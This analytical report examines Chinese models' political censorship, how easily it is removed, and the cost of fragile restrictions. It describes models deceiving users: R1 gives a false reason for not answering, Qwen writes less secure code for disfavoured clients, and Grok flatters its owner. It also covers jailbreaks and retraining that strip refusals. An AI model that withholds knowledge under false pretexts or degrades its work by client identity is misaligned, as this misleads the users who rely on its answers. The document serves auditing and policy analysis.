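| CrowdStrike | DeepSeek R1 | none → industrial control system in Tibet | 19% → 27.2% | +8.2 | +43% |
| Luria | Qwen3-Coder | Chinese → US defence contractor | 59% → 70% | +11 | +19% |
| Luria, secure code requested | Qwen3-Coder | neutral → US defence contractor | 59% → 74% | +15 | +27% |
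| Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran | six models | none → critical industry | 14.0% → 11.4% | −2.7 | −19% |

Hirundo's statistical tests suggest that the gaps it found aren't due to chance, but those gaps may not appear in other work. The company tested one model on one task, and it picked that task because it had shown the clearest gap in a small trial of 11 tasks. It also compared the US contractor with a Chinese contractor in one result and with neutral clients in another, which leaves some room to report the most striking contrasts.

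Hirundo then altered the model to remove its political alignment. On the company's own test, the share of censored, biased or propagandistic answers fell from 46.6% to 4.0%, and none of the three gaps in code security remained statistically significant. A significant gap remained in one other comparison, between the US contractor and a neutral client. Hirundo attributes this to the type of organisation rather than the country, but it could also mean that the repair was incomplete.

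Luria presents the experiment as proof that the weakness is in the weights, but that was already the obvious explanation after the model had been run privately with identical requests. Showing that political training caused the weakness is harder. Hirundo would need to compare its altered model with one that had received the same amount of unrelated training, because almost any retraining might have changed the code. The company concedes that it can't tell whether anyone put the gaps there on purpose. By the start of November, no independent group had repeated the test.

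### The effort of testing

A company can't rule out such effects by asking a model for one program and inspecting it. Booz Allen criticises buyers who do this, because a single program is only one sample.

A tester would need about 410 programs with the client's name and 410 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in flaws from 19% to 27.2%, at the usual 5% significance level. CrowdStrike had 250 for each instruction. Detecting a rise half that size would take nearly four times as many. Someone then has to check every program, because automatic scanners miss some flaws, as the 24 vulnerable programs in the *SecDrift* sample show.

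A company that builds on a censored model has the extra work of testing it for refusals and false answers, particularly if its product operates in several languages. In May 2025 the public research project SpeechMap found that Qwen3 models censored criticism of China most thoroughly in Chinese, but also in English and, less consistently, in Finnish. Compressing or retraining a model can change its restrictions, as it did with R1 1776, so the company should repeat the tests on the version it will use.

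Developers would need to do much of the security testing anyway, because in Hirundo's experiment 59% of the programs were hackable even for the more favoured of the two defence contractors. A review thorough enough to catch those flaws should also catch most of the additional ones in the code for the less favoured contractor. Censorship adds more work for questions about history and politics, where a company may have no routine for checking answers and no list of the subjects on which its model is unreliable.

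### How narrow the cost is

Political censorship seems to make models only slightly less useful for most ordinary work. CrowdStrike found that R1's code was often comparable to that of other leading models when the instructions contained no trigger. Adding censorship in the Taiwan experiment and removing it in Perplexity's retraining both changed general benchmark scores only slightly.

Multiverse Computing's *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking-Uncensored Release* (2025) claims that the company's decensored model behaves identically to the original on prompts the original didn't censor. The announcement gives no figures, and steering experiments by the company's researchers lowered the same base model's score on hard engineering questions. The process of removing the censorship may have damaged the model, so the lower score doesn't show that the censorship was useful.

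Most people use language models for tasks such as writing, programming and everyday advice, which seldom involve the restricted subjects. If one request in 1,000 did, and the model censored 90% of those, a typical user would get a censored answer about once in 1,100 requests. The true share of such requests is uncertain, but it would have to be far higher for censorship to affect most users' daily work.

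Censorship reduces a model's usefulness more for some users than for others, which an average doesn't show. A Uyghur organisation, a journalist covering China or a historian of the Mao era might encounter the restriction in most of their work. Spillover also affects people with no interest in Chinese politics, such as a tourist asking about the Great Wall or a campaigner planning a lawful petition in a democracy. A general benchmark contains few requests like theirs, so a model can serve these users badly and still score as well as its competitors.

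## The cost to the developer's credibility

People can check only a few of a model's answers and have to trust the rest. Companies that build on the model also rely on what the developer has told them about its behaviour. The developer therefore needs people to believe that the model's answers accurately reflect what it has learned, that the restrictions on it work, and that the developer has been open about what is restricted. A fragile restriction can undermine all three beliefs, because sooner or later somebody gets past it and publishes what they found.

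### When the hidden answer comes out

A model that lacks a fact has an innocent reason for not giving it. In January 2025, R1 seemed to have such a reason when users asked about the Tiananmen Square protests. It replied that it wasn't sure how to approach such questions yet, and proposed mathematics or coding instead. Within days of R1's release, *Auditing AI Bias* (Rager and Bau, 2025) got the same model to reason before it answered. R1 then described protests led by students and workers, their demands for free speech and an end to corruption, the declaration of martial law, and a death toll that it put in the thousands. It had the information when it first declined to answer, so the reason it gave users was false.

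This kind of exposure is damaging because it shows that the model didn't lack the information. It doesn't show who wanted the information withheld, though, since a host's hidden instructions can suppress an answer that the weights would otherwise give. A single recovered detail may also be a lucky guess. The case against a developer is strongest when a private copy of the weights withholds many precise facts and later gives most of them, as Casademunt and colleagues found with the Qwen models.

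Every copy of R1 contains evidence that the model withholds facts it learned in training. If DeepSeek had kept those facts out of the training text, R1 would only have looked ill-informed.

The loss of trust should also depend on what the model does instead of answering. Suppose a model won't give a straight answer to 2 of 100 history questions. If it openly refuses those two, the user can rely on the other 98 as much as before. If it answers all 100 and two of the answers are official falsehoods, a user who doesn't know which subjects are sensitive has to check all 100 to find them. R1's apology falls somewhere in between, since the user can see that it didn't answer but gets a misleading reason.

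Some users come across a restriction without looking for one. In April 2026 CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava, asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries, on subjects from cuisine to press freedom. Asked how Australia views the international order, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 wrote one vague sentence about Australia, then described China's achievements under Communist Party leadership. Of the 5,760 English answers, 551 (9.6%) replaced much or all of the content about the country with content about China. The table gives the rate for the ten most sensitive topics.

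| Model | Questions in English | Questions in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

CEIAS analysed Taiwan separately, and 81% of the answers about it had the same fault. Qwen's answer to a question about Taiwan's national cuisine began with the claim that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

Claude scored all the answers, and each model was asked each question only once per language. The questions were sent through OpenRouter, which forwards them to various hosting companies. These hosts may add their own instructions or run altered copies of the models, so they may have caused some of the failures. But a user who asks about Australia and gets a statement of Chinese foreign policy will probably blame the model's developer.

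### Restrictions that don't hold

Outsiders can test a developer's claim that its model refuses dangerous requests. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, did so with three DeepSeek models in September 2025. The most secure of them, R1-0528, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common technique for getting around refusals, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

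Newer Chinese models can do better on such tests. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model, made by the company formerly called Zhipu, refused most of 30 malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when testers used such a technique. It never refused during ten tasks that involved building working exploits but had no openly malicious purpose. CAISI also warns that prompt-based tests give only a lower bound on how easily people can misuse an open-weight model, because anyone who hosts it can remove the refusals.

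An American congressional report from November 2026 estimates the cost of reducing the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest open-weight model from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6% at $4,400. These figures come from Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a news summary based on about the first 20 of the report's 50 pages.

A developer can avoid most of this embarrassment by saying only that its own service refuses certain requests and that the released model does too until somebody alters it. If it instead promises without qualification that the model is safe, altered copies contradict that promise, and the developer can't withdraw them.

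Political censorship is a special case, because the developer hasn't promised users that it will work. A user who learns that Qwen's censorship can be removed is unlikely to think less of Alibaba for censoring the model badly. That failure matters to the Chinese authorities, who hold companies responsible for what their models write.

### Undisclosed restrictions

A developer that published a full list of its restrictions would have little left for anyone to expose. Publishing safety restrictions is fairly easy, since few people object to a rule against helping with bombs. But a list of politically forbidden subjects would direct readers to those subjects, and CEIAS notes that the keyword lists Chinese companies have to keep aren't public.

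As a result, outsiders usually announce the restriction before the developer does. Interpretic AI and Hirundo published their measurements of Qwen models in October 2026. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports finding no response from Alibaba's Qwen team by 1 November. The lack of a response leaves the two companies to define what Alibaba restricts, though it doesn't confirm their measurements.

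Companies that build on another developer's model can also fail to disclose it. According to Bot Mutiny, the congressional report describes how Anysphere, an American company, built the main model in its coding tool Cursor on a Moonshot model. The public learned of this only after an independent developer identified it. Any doubts people have about Moonshot therefore extend to Anysphere, and the lack of disclosure gives them reason to doubt Anysphere's candour as well.

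People who use the finished product often know even less. *Guided Intelligence*, a report from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, warns that Europeans could encounter Chinese government narratives in a chatbot without knowing that it runs on a Chinese model. The agency's job is to counter foreign influence, so it has a professional interest in the subject.

### How outsiders have judged Chinese developers

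In October 2026, CBS News brought the criticism to a general audience with *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*. CBS reported that Qwen doesn't acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 Hong Kong protests, has "no memory of Tiananmen Square", and won't tolerate Winnie the Pooh, a nickname for Xi Jinping among Chinese critics. These findings concern the model's honesty, but CBS mixes two explanations for them. "Programmed for censorship" implies that the model withholds something, while a model with no memory of an event has nothing to withhold. The first description is more accurate, because Casademunt and colleagues recovered many suppressed facts from Qwen models.

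CBS also calls Qwen a model with more than 3 billion downloads. That number is the total for a family of over 460 models (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*), an average of about 6.5 million per model. A finding about one of these models may not apply to the others.

CAISI has done the most systematic government testing. It asks models about subjects on which the Chinese government has an official position and counts how many official talking points the answers agree with. In the September 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading talking points as the American models. The rates were fairly low. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

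CAISI then expanded the set of questions, so its later scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. On the new set, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI presents this as a measure of censorship, but it detects propaganda better than it detects refusals. A model that refused every question would presumably score close to zero, because a flat refusal doesn't express agreement with any talking point. CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 covers abilities, security and safety refusals, but doesn't test for political censorship.

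CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and is the AI industry's main contact in the US government for testing. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. When it published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited them as evidence that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. But CAISI also reports favorable findings about Chinese models. It called Kimi relatively uncensored in English, and CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release. The political interest is more likely to affect which questions CAISI asks and which results the department promotes than the scores.

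The congressional report came from a more openly political source. Two Republican chairmen led the seven-month investigation behind House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026). The committees requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, received classified briefings, and consulted leading AI developers, who compete with the Chinese companies. Their first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative. The chairmen compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American phone carriers bought because it was cheap and worked, and which Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. How the chairmen want people to interpret the evidence is clear from the accompanying press release, House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

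In April 2025, the House Select Committee on China's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) called DeepSeek a profound threat to national security and alleged that its model covertly censored information. Since then, censorship seems to have become a smaller part of the committees' case. In an April 2026 letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) put manipulation and suppression of information first among three severe risks, but none of the five main findings in November names censorship. They deal with use that is hard to track, low prices, copying from American models, dependence on China, and risks that ordinary tests may miss.

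In *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Gao and Huang (2026) dismiss such criticism as a US campaign to spread fear, uncertainty and doubt about Chinese models. They have a point about motives, since several of the American critics would gain commercially or politically if companies stopped using these models. But academic researchers with less at stake, including Pan and Xu, found the same pattern of refusals and false answers.

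### Why companies use the models anyway

When Baidu launched its chatbot Ernie Bot in 2023, many observers expected censorship to hold Chinese models back. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that DeepSeek and others have since proved them wrong, and the download figures support this:

- Downloads of DeepSeek models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, according to CAISI.
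- Qwen's total overtook that of Meta's Llama models in 2025, as the Taipei Times (2025) reported, and passed 3 billion by August 2026.
- Chinese models made up 41% of a year's downloads on the main website for open models, according to the congressional report.

Buyers could be using these models because they never encounter the censorship, accept it, or remove it. The evidence for business users mostly supports the first explanation. Bot Mutiny reports that Airbnb uses versions of Qwen to handle roughly 80,000 customer interactions and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls every day. Customer support questions, such as refund requests, rarely involve censored subjects like Falun Gong. Even if one customer interaction in 100,000 did, Airbnb would see less than one a day on average. A travel company is probably more exposed than most businesses, though, given what Qwen wrote about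 Taiwanese food.

Price explains much of the remaining appeal of Chinese models. The committees' letter to Airbnb quotes the company as saying it preferred Qwen to American models because Qwen is "fast and cheap". When CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with the most cost-competitive American model, DeepSeek was more cost-efficient on five of seven tests. Companies that want an open-weight model also have few good American options. In the latest independent ranking that the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies says that companies will always ignore security and safety to save money. That may be unfair to companies that use a chatbot only for low-risk tasks, such as answering questions about refunds.

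Removal appears to be the least common reason. Airbnb customised its Qwen models, but Bot Mutiny's account mentions no attempt to decensor them. *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers building on Chinese models "struggled to remove" the official slant. Perplexity and Nous Research succeeded, but they trained their models specifically to remove censorship and had the expertise to do it. An ordinary customer adapting a model for its own product may not try, or may remove only the refusals.

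Download figures also leave out everyone who decided against a Chinese model. Willison, in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks people "vastly underestimate" how many companies can't use Qwen or DeepSeek because they come from China. Some of these companies know that a private copy can't send their data to its developer. They still worry about hidden flaws in the code it writes and about the influence of Chinese values, and they can't rule out either without seeing the training data. If Lambert is right, these companies distrust the models because of where they come from, and removing the censorship wouldn't restore their trust.

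The public may be less forgiving than software developers. IANS's *Chinese AI models lack credible data due to censorship* (2026), which summarises an article in East Asia Forum, reports an estimated 171 million downloads of DeepSeek's app in 2025 and 35 million in the first half of 2026. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 70 million, 59% lower than in 2025. Censorship is only one possible cause. The 2025 figure includes a surge of interest after R1's release, and Australia, Taiwan and Italy have barred DeepSeek from government systems, partly for security reasons. The article adds that most large companies still contract with American providers or use the big American cloud platforms, where Chinese models are much less common.

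Less censorship hasn't reliably brought more users either. Kimi K2 Thinking was relatively uncensored in English, but it got only 10% as many downloads in its first month as R1 did. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't settle the question, but censorship is evidently not the main thing developers consider.

A company's use of a model is a poor measure of its trust in the developer. According to Bot Mutiny, neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one. Airbnb runs its copies on computers in the US, so it doesn't have to trust Alibaba with its customers' messages. CAISI and CEIAS tested models rather than people, so their results don't measure trust either. Measuring trust would take an experiment in which some people get an open refusal, others a partial answer with an explanation, and others a false answer that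 they later learn is false. The researchers would have to ask about the developer as well as the answer, because a person can find a refusal annoying and still think the company is honest.

### The same test for Western developers

Western companies that release open weights have the same problem when they claim their restrictions work. Hossain and colleagues altered Llama and Mistral models, including versions trained to resist such changes, and the models became about as harmful as the Chinese ones. The failure of a safety promise is more serious than the failure of political censorship because the public was relying on the restriction to prevent harm.

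A safety refusal does less damage to a developer's claim that its model is honest. If a model refuses to explain how to make a poison and somebody later extracts the recipe, the model hasn't deceived anyone, because it never claimed not to know. If a Western model claimed ignorance instead, it would be deceiving its users.

American models also have a mixed record on political honesty. Osmonbekov reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus, too, gave Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI or Anthropic wanted this, but their users can still get a slanted answer without warning.

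Deliberate steering is a more direct parallel. In the Lawfare article *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, Uren (2025) compares DeepSeek with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok's answers had rated Musk fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and better at resurrection than Jesus Christ. Uren concludes that imposing an ideology on a model produces unexpected results, and that the episode raises doubts about Grok's answers where Musk's interests are at stake.

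The comparison is reasonable but rests on a couple of absurd examples. Uren gives no figures for how often Grok favoured Musk, and the examples don't show whether xAI trained the flattery in, added it through hidden instructions, or caused it by accident. Grok also shows why a low refusal rate isn't enough to earn trust. Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for political criticism in the Oversight Board's tests, but a model can answer every such request and still flatter its owner. Users can at least notice absurd flattery. They would find it much harder to notice a small, consistent slant in answers about Musk's businesses or about any other developer.

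### What open weights let outsiders find

Rager and Bau, whose work exposed R1's knowledge of Tiananmen, argue that training gives every model goals and biases that its users, and often its developers, don't know about. The only protection, they say, is for independent people to examine the model's internals, which DeepSeek made possible by releasing R1's weights. They called that decision "highly commendable", although they also expected an audit to convince many users not to trust the model. No other leading reasoning model at the time was nearly as transparent.

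In their own audit, Rager and Bau got R1 to list subjects it should avoid. In English it named seven, including the Tiananmen protests, Falun Gong, and independence for Tibet, Taiwan and Hong Kong. The list in Chinese was far broader and covered any misconduct by the Chinese government or the Communist Party, including in historical events. Rager and Bau caution that they don't fully understand how such lists relate to the model's behaviour. They had introduced the idea of forbidden subjects themselves, so R1 may have written a plausible list of what China censors rather than one specific to its own training.

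The China Media Project (2026), a research group that follows Chinese media, adapted the approach to Qwen. Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026) reports that Qwen3, when asked about China's international reputation, wrote that it had to follow specific guidelines and keep its answer positive. CEIAS reports that the guidelines became "neutral and objective" when the questions were about the United States, Kenya and Belgium. This contrast is more convincing than a single list of guidelines would be, because a model that was making up guidelines in response to the prompt would be less likely to treat China differently. Qwen3 could still have been describing a habit learned from examples rather than written rules from Alibaba.

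Audits can also help a developer, as Perplexity learned when Rager, Bau and their colleagues found the refusals in the compressed version of its R1 1776 model. Closed models rarely get this kind of outside inspection. Outsiders can question them and count the refusals, but can't look inside for knowledge that a model withholds.

Releasing the weights is therefore a form of openness, but it doesn't disclose the restrictions. Outsiders still have to find them, and some are outside the weights. *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026) reports that SpeechMap got many error messages when it asked Alibaba's commercial model Qwen-Max questions critical of China. SpeechMap took these as a sign of a second layer of censorship in the service, which nobody could have found by inspecting the downloadable models.

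Rager and Bau acknowledge in a footnote that publishing audit methods is risky, because a developer who knows how outsiders look for a restriction can train the model to pass their tests while keeping the restriction. They thought publication was worthwhile in this case because similar techniques were already well known, but said future methods would need more careful thought.

DeepSeek's censorship is so well documented partly because DeepSeek let everyone examine the model. A company that keeps its weights private gives critics much less to work with, which gives developers an awkward incentive to be less open. Auditors find suppressed knowledge by getting the model to reveal it, so a restriction that nobody could get around would also be harder to document. Fragile restrictions embarrass the developer, but they also let users learn what the developer didn't tell them.

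## Whether fragility defeats the aim of controlling outputs

The fragility argument has three steps:

1. People can easily get around an embedded restriction, so it doesn't control who gets the information.
2. The restriction still burdens ordinary users and makes people trust its developer less.
3. A restriction that fails at its purpose and has these costs isn't worth having, so the developer should drop it.

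People who argue for the premises don't necessarily accept the conclusion. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) support the first premise in *LLM Censorship*, arguing that filtering can't guarantee safety without severely limiting a model's usefulness, but they want developers to add other controls rather than give up. Von Csefalvay (2025) supports the second premise in *Seatbelts and straitjackets*, which describes DeepSeek's chatbot starting to answer questions about China's human rights record and then breaking off. The essay argues that such incidents lead people to suspect every new model of serving its sponsor. But von Csefalvay wants models to refuse to explain how to make mustard gas, and objects more to who sets the limits than to how weak they are.

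The first half of premise 1 holds for any model that people can download and retrain, but the second half doesn't follow from it. Censorship that anyone could remove still limits a model's outputs for everyone who doesn't try to remove it, and most people who download a model never alter it.

Premise 2 is true, but much of the burden doesn't come from fragility. A tourist who can't get advice about the Great Wall would be worse off with an unbreakable restriction, because then even rewording the question wouldn't help. Fragility mainly adds embarrassment when somebody publishes an answer that the model had withheld.

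Whether premise 3 is true depends on what the restriction is for. A developer may want to keep most people uninformed, satisfy a regulator, or stop a rare user from doing something terrible. The same amount of leakage can defeat one of these aims without harming another.

### Censorship that leaks

Governments have long relied on censorship that people can get around. In *Censored* (2018), the political scientist Margaret Roberts describes China's internet controls as porous. A determined person could reach blocked websites, but most people didn't bother. In her account, censorship works like a tax on information, through fear of punishment, friction (extra time, money or trouble) and flooding (a mass of competing material). Friction and flooding can help a government avoid resistance because people may not notice them.

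How well fragile censorship works depends on how much people want to know. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people are curious about a banned subject and 700 of them would spend less than a minute on it. Censorship that takes a minute to get around would still stop those 700, however simple the workaround is. The government can deal with the other 300 by other means, such as surveillance.

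Friction can still work in a chatbot, even though rewording a question takes seconds, because a person has to suspect that something is missing before they reword anything. Pan and Xu, who draw on Roberts, treat a completely inaccurate answer as a sign of censorship because it makes the correct information harder to obtain. They also note that a chatbot usually gives some reply, if only an apology or an excuse, which makes the suppression less obvious than a blocked page.

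Censorship through fear also applies to hosted chatbots. China's current national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), calls for companies to take measures such as suspending users who repeatedly enter forbidden material, and to announce this rule in advance. In manual tests, Pan and Xu found censorship of whole conversations and accounts as well as single answers. Certain questions made Ernie Bot suggest a change of subject and erase the conversation from the user's history. Companies can't suspend users or erase their conversations when they run a private copy of a model.

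A stock answer resembles flooding on a small scale because it replaces facts with official prose. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, warns that Chinese models can spread Beijing's preferred narratives in the same way as they are adopted worldwide.

The same censored model can withhold a fact fairly well in mainland China but hardly at all in Germany. A person in Berlin who doubts Qwen's account of Xinjiang can easily ask another chatbot. In mainland China, the government began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, and domestic chatbots all have to follow the same content rules.

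One person can also decensor a model for everyone else, whereas each reader has to get past a firewall separately. Webster doubts that this threatens the Communist Party, because going online in China involves several layers of identity checks and surveillance, and running the most capable open models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. The hardware argument is weaker, since people don't need a leading model to learn what happened in 1989, and smaller models run on a laptop.

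Censored content that leaks from a chatbot may matter less than the same content on social media. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests this could be one reason Chinese regulation of language models eased slightly. A chatbot answers one person at a time, so an occasional slip about Taiwan doesn't threaten the party's control the way a viral post would. A user can copy the answer into a post, but the platform's censors can then delete the post.

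Roberts's evidence comes from websites and social media and predates the wide use of chatbots. To find out how well the account applies to chatbots, researchers would have to record how many users give up after a refusal or believe a false reply, rather than count answers.

### What Chinese law requires

A company may train in a restriction simply because it has to. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023, apply to anyone who offers generated text, images or other content to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. They exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public.

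Article 4 requires services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values". It prohibits content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image, undermines national unity, or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred or obscenity. Chinese law thus puts political censorship in the same clause as what other countries would call safety rules.

Providers whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people must also carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. If a provider discovers illegal content, it must stop it, correct the model through further training and report the incident. Officials can demand an explanation of the training data and labelling rules. Penalties range from warnings to suspension of the service, and providers can be prosecuted if the violation is a crime.

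Chinese regulators do not demand perfect control of outputs. A draft regulation from April 2023 would have required developers to ensure that all training data and outputs were true and accurate, which the Carnegie Endowment calls effectively impossible. After researchers objected and Baidu and other companies lobbied, the final version requires effective measures to improve accuracy. Officials accepted filings from 64 services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. In their audits, officials look for a high rate of appropriate answers to politically sensitive questions rather than a perfect record.

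The current national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, quantifies this. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and builds on a technical document from February 2024.

| What the test measures | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of 31 listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | at least 90% |
| Refusals of questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | at least 95% |
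| Refusals of questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | at most 5% |

The 90% mark is in the standard's main text, and the two marks for refusals are in an appendix of reference methods. "GB/T" means that the standard is recommended, not compulsory. Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who translated the Standardization Administration of China's text, consider it unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are, given how fiercely companies compete. But the standard is meant to support the filing process, so a company that ignored it would put its own approval at risk.

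The Diplomat (2025), writing before this version appeared, joked that a patient user could wait for the 10% of unsafe answers that the rules apparently allow. The 10% is an average over 31 risks, including gender discrimination and the disclosure of trade secrets, and not an allowance for political questions. A company could meet the minimum with 400 of its 2,000 questions on the eight risks listed under socialist values. A random sample of 1,000 would then contain about 200 of these questions, and the model could fail half of them and still pass if it made no other mistakes. The separate refusal test makes such a lopsided result less likely.

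Companies have a reason to aim above the pass marks. A model that refuses 95% of forbidden questions on average would fail a 300-question test with a 95% pass mark about 43% of the time by chance. A model that refuses 97% would fail about 2% of the time.

The limit on unnecessary refusals may have changed how models censor. The test questions that a model should answer must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, so a company can't pass by having its model refuse everything on these topics. The model also mustn't write anything that harms the national image. Reciting the official account meets both requirements. This may be why recent Qwen models refuse less and repeat more propaganda, though only Alibaba could confirm it.

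The standard also helps explain why companies put restrictions in the weights. It defines model-generated content as what the model directly outputs, before any other processing. Read literally, this definition means a company can't pass the 90% test with a filter alone. It still needs a filter, because another clause requires providers to screen what users type.

The standard requires filtering of training text but allows some unacceptable material to remain. At least 98% of sampled items must pass automatic checks, so in a collection of a billion documents, 20 million could fail without breaking the limit. This margin may partly explain why censored models retain as much information as they do.

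The standard specifies which subjects the refusal test questions must cover, but it doesn't require testers to disguise the questions or try retraining the model. A company that assesses itself also builds its own question banks. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek were among the organisations that drafted the standard. If a company's aim is to pass the tests, a restriction that retraining can remove is still sufficient.

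Compliance is a weaker explanation for censorship in the weights that companies publish for use abroad. The wording of Article 2 apparently allows a company to train one version for its Chinese service and release another without the political training, though other Chinese laws might still apply. DeepSeek's distilled models came close to this, whether or not the company intended it. But a second version costs money, and anyone who offered it to the public in mainland China would have to add the restrictions.

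### China's choice between openness and control

The Chinese government could stop companies from publishing weights if it considered the leaks intolerable. In August 2026 Webster argued that the government was embracing open models without having decided how to balance openness against control. Xi Jinping had called for encouraging open source in July, which some observers took as a full endorsement. In the same speech he also called for "security and controllability", and he ended by calling for better safeguards against loss of control.

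Webster considers political dissent an unlikely reason for a crackdown. A serious cyberattack seems more likely to trigger one, as does a demonstration that a model could help someone develop a pathogen. Even then, officials could keep allowing open releases but require companies to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training text or strengthen refusals. Webster also cites a consensus in Silicon Valley that Chinese models are roughly six months behind the leading American ones, so officials may expect American companies to encounter new dangers first.

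The government's later proposals mostly fit this reading. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), they would cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The ministry's stated concerns include systems that can write and modify malware by themselves.

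Exporters had to register certain transfers immediately, although the public consultation ran until 15 November. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports that, according to an account affiliated with Chinese state television, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October. The Jamestown Foundation thinks Beijing may add a "tiered governance" system for open-weight models.

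China's content rules apply to services in China and barely cover weights published for foreigners. The proposed export controls would cover transfers of the technology but not online services. Beijing seems to worry about weights mainly because of what people could do with them, rather than what they could reveal about Tiananmen. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that leaks through open weights defeat its political aim.

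### The same leak under two aims

Retraining removes safety refusals as easily as political ones. Even if this fragility makes political restrictions pointless, it does not follow that safety refusals in downloadable models are pointless too, because the two differ in how much restricted output can get through before they stop serving their purpose. Few people who make this argument against political restrictions would accept it for safety refusals.

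Suppose 1,000 people ask a model for something it is meant to withhold, and 5% of them get it. That is good enough for a censor who wants most people not to know, since 950 didn't get the answer, but a developer who meant to stop every dangerous user has failed 50 times.

Both numbers overstate the model's effect, because some people would find the information elsewhere. The table compares a case where 10% of people could find it elsewhere with one where 90% could, and assumes that people who get past the restriction are as likely to have another source as those who don't.

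| Outcome (invented numbers) | 10% could find it elsewhere | 90% could find it elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Refused by the model and still uninformed | 855 | 95 |
| Informed only because the restriction leaked | 45 | 5 |
| Informed only by the model if it had no restriction | 900 | 100 |

The harder information is to find elsewhere, the more a restriction on it achieves, and the more damage each leak does. Facts about Tiananmen are easy to find in Europe, as are dangerous facts that any chemistry textbook contains, so restricting them achieves little and leaking them does little damage.

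The last row of the table shows why a safety refusal can still be worth having even if some people get past it. In the first case, 900 people would learn something dangerous only from the model without the refusal, and 45 would with it. That reduction is valuable if harm rises in proportion to the number of people, as it might with simple scams, but 45 is far too many if a single success could kill thousands. With 100 dangerous users, keeping the chance that even one gets through below 1% would require each user's chance to be no more than about 1 in 10,000.

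Webster notes that an attacker who gets an answer still needs expertise and computing power to carry out the attack. A refusal can be one obstacle among several, and it doesn't have to be perfect if the others are strong.

The people who get past the restrictions aren't a random sample. On political subjects, many of them already know the censored information, as Pan and Xu point out, so they learn little from the model. On weapons, the most persistent users may be the most dangerous. The 5% who get through therefore undermine a censor's aim less than a random 5% would, but may undermine a safety team's aim more.

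Whether fragility defeats a restriction depends more on the restriction's aim than on whether we call it political or safety-related. A refusal to write abusive messages is useful if it discourages most people, as porous censorship does. But a government trying to hide a single state secret needs the restriction to work every time.

None of this justifies political censorship, which is objectionable because it can succeed at keeping people ignorant. Von Csefalvay's question about whose values a model should follow would be just as pressing if nobody could get around the restriction.

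### Why no output filter can be complete

Glukhov and colleagues argue that developers who need a limit to hold every time cannot, in general, rely on a filter to catch whatever the model lets through. They distinguish semantic filters, which judge what a text means, from syntactic ones, which look for fixed patterns such as words on a list.

Glukhov and colleagues base their first result on a theorem that Rice published in 1953. Under this theorem, no procedure can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Some programs are malicious and others aren't, so no filter can sort all of them correctly. The researchers acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because it assumes unlimited memory, but they point to virus detection as evidence that the problem is hard in practice too.

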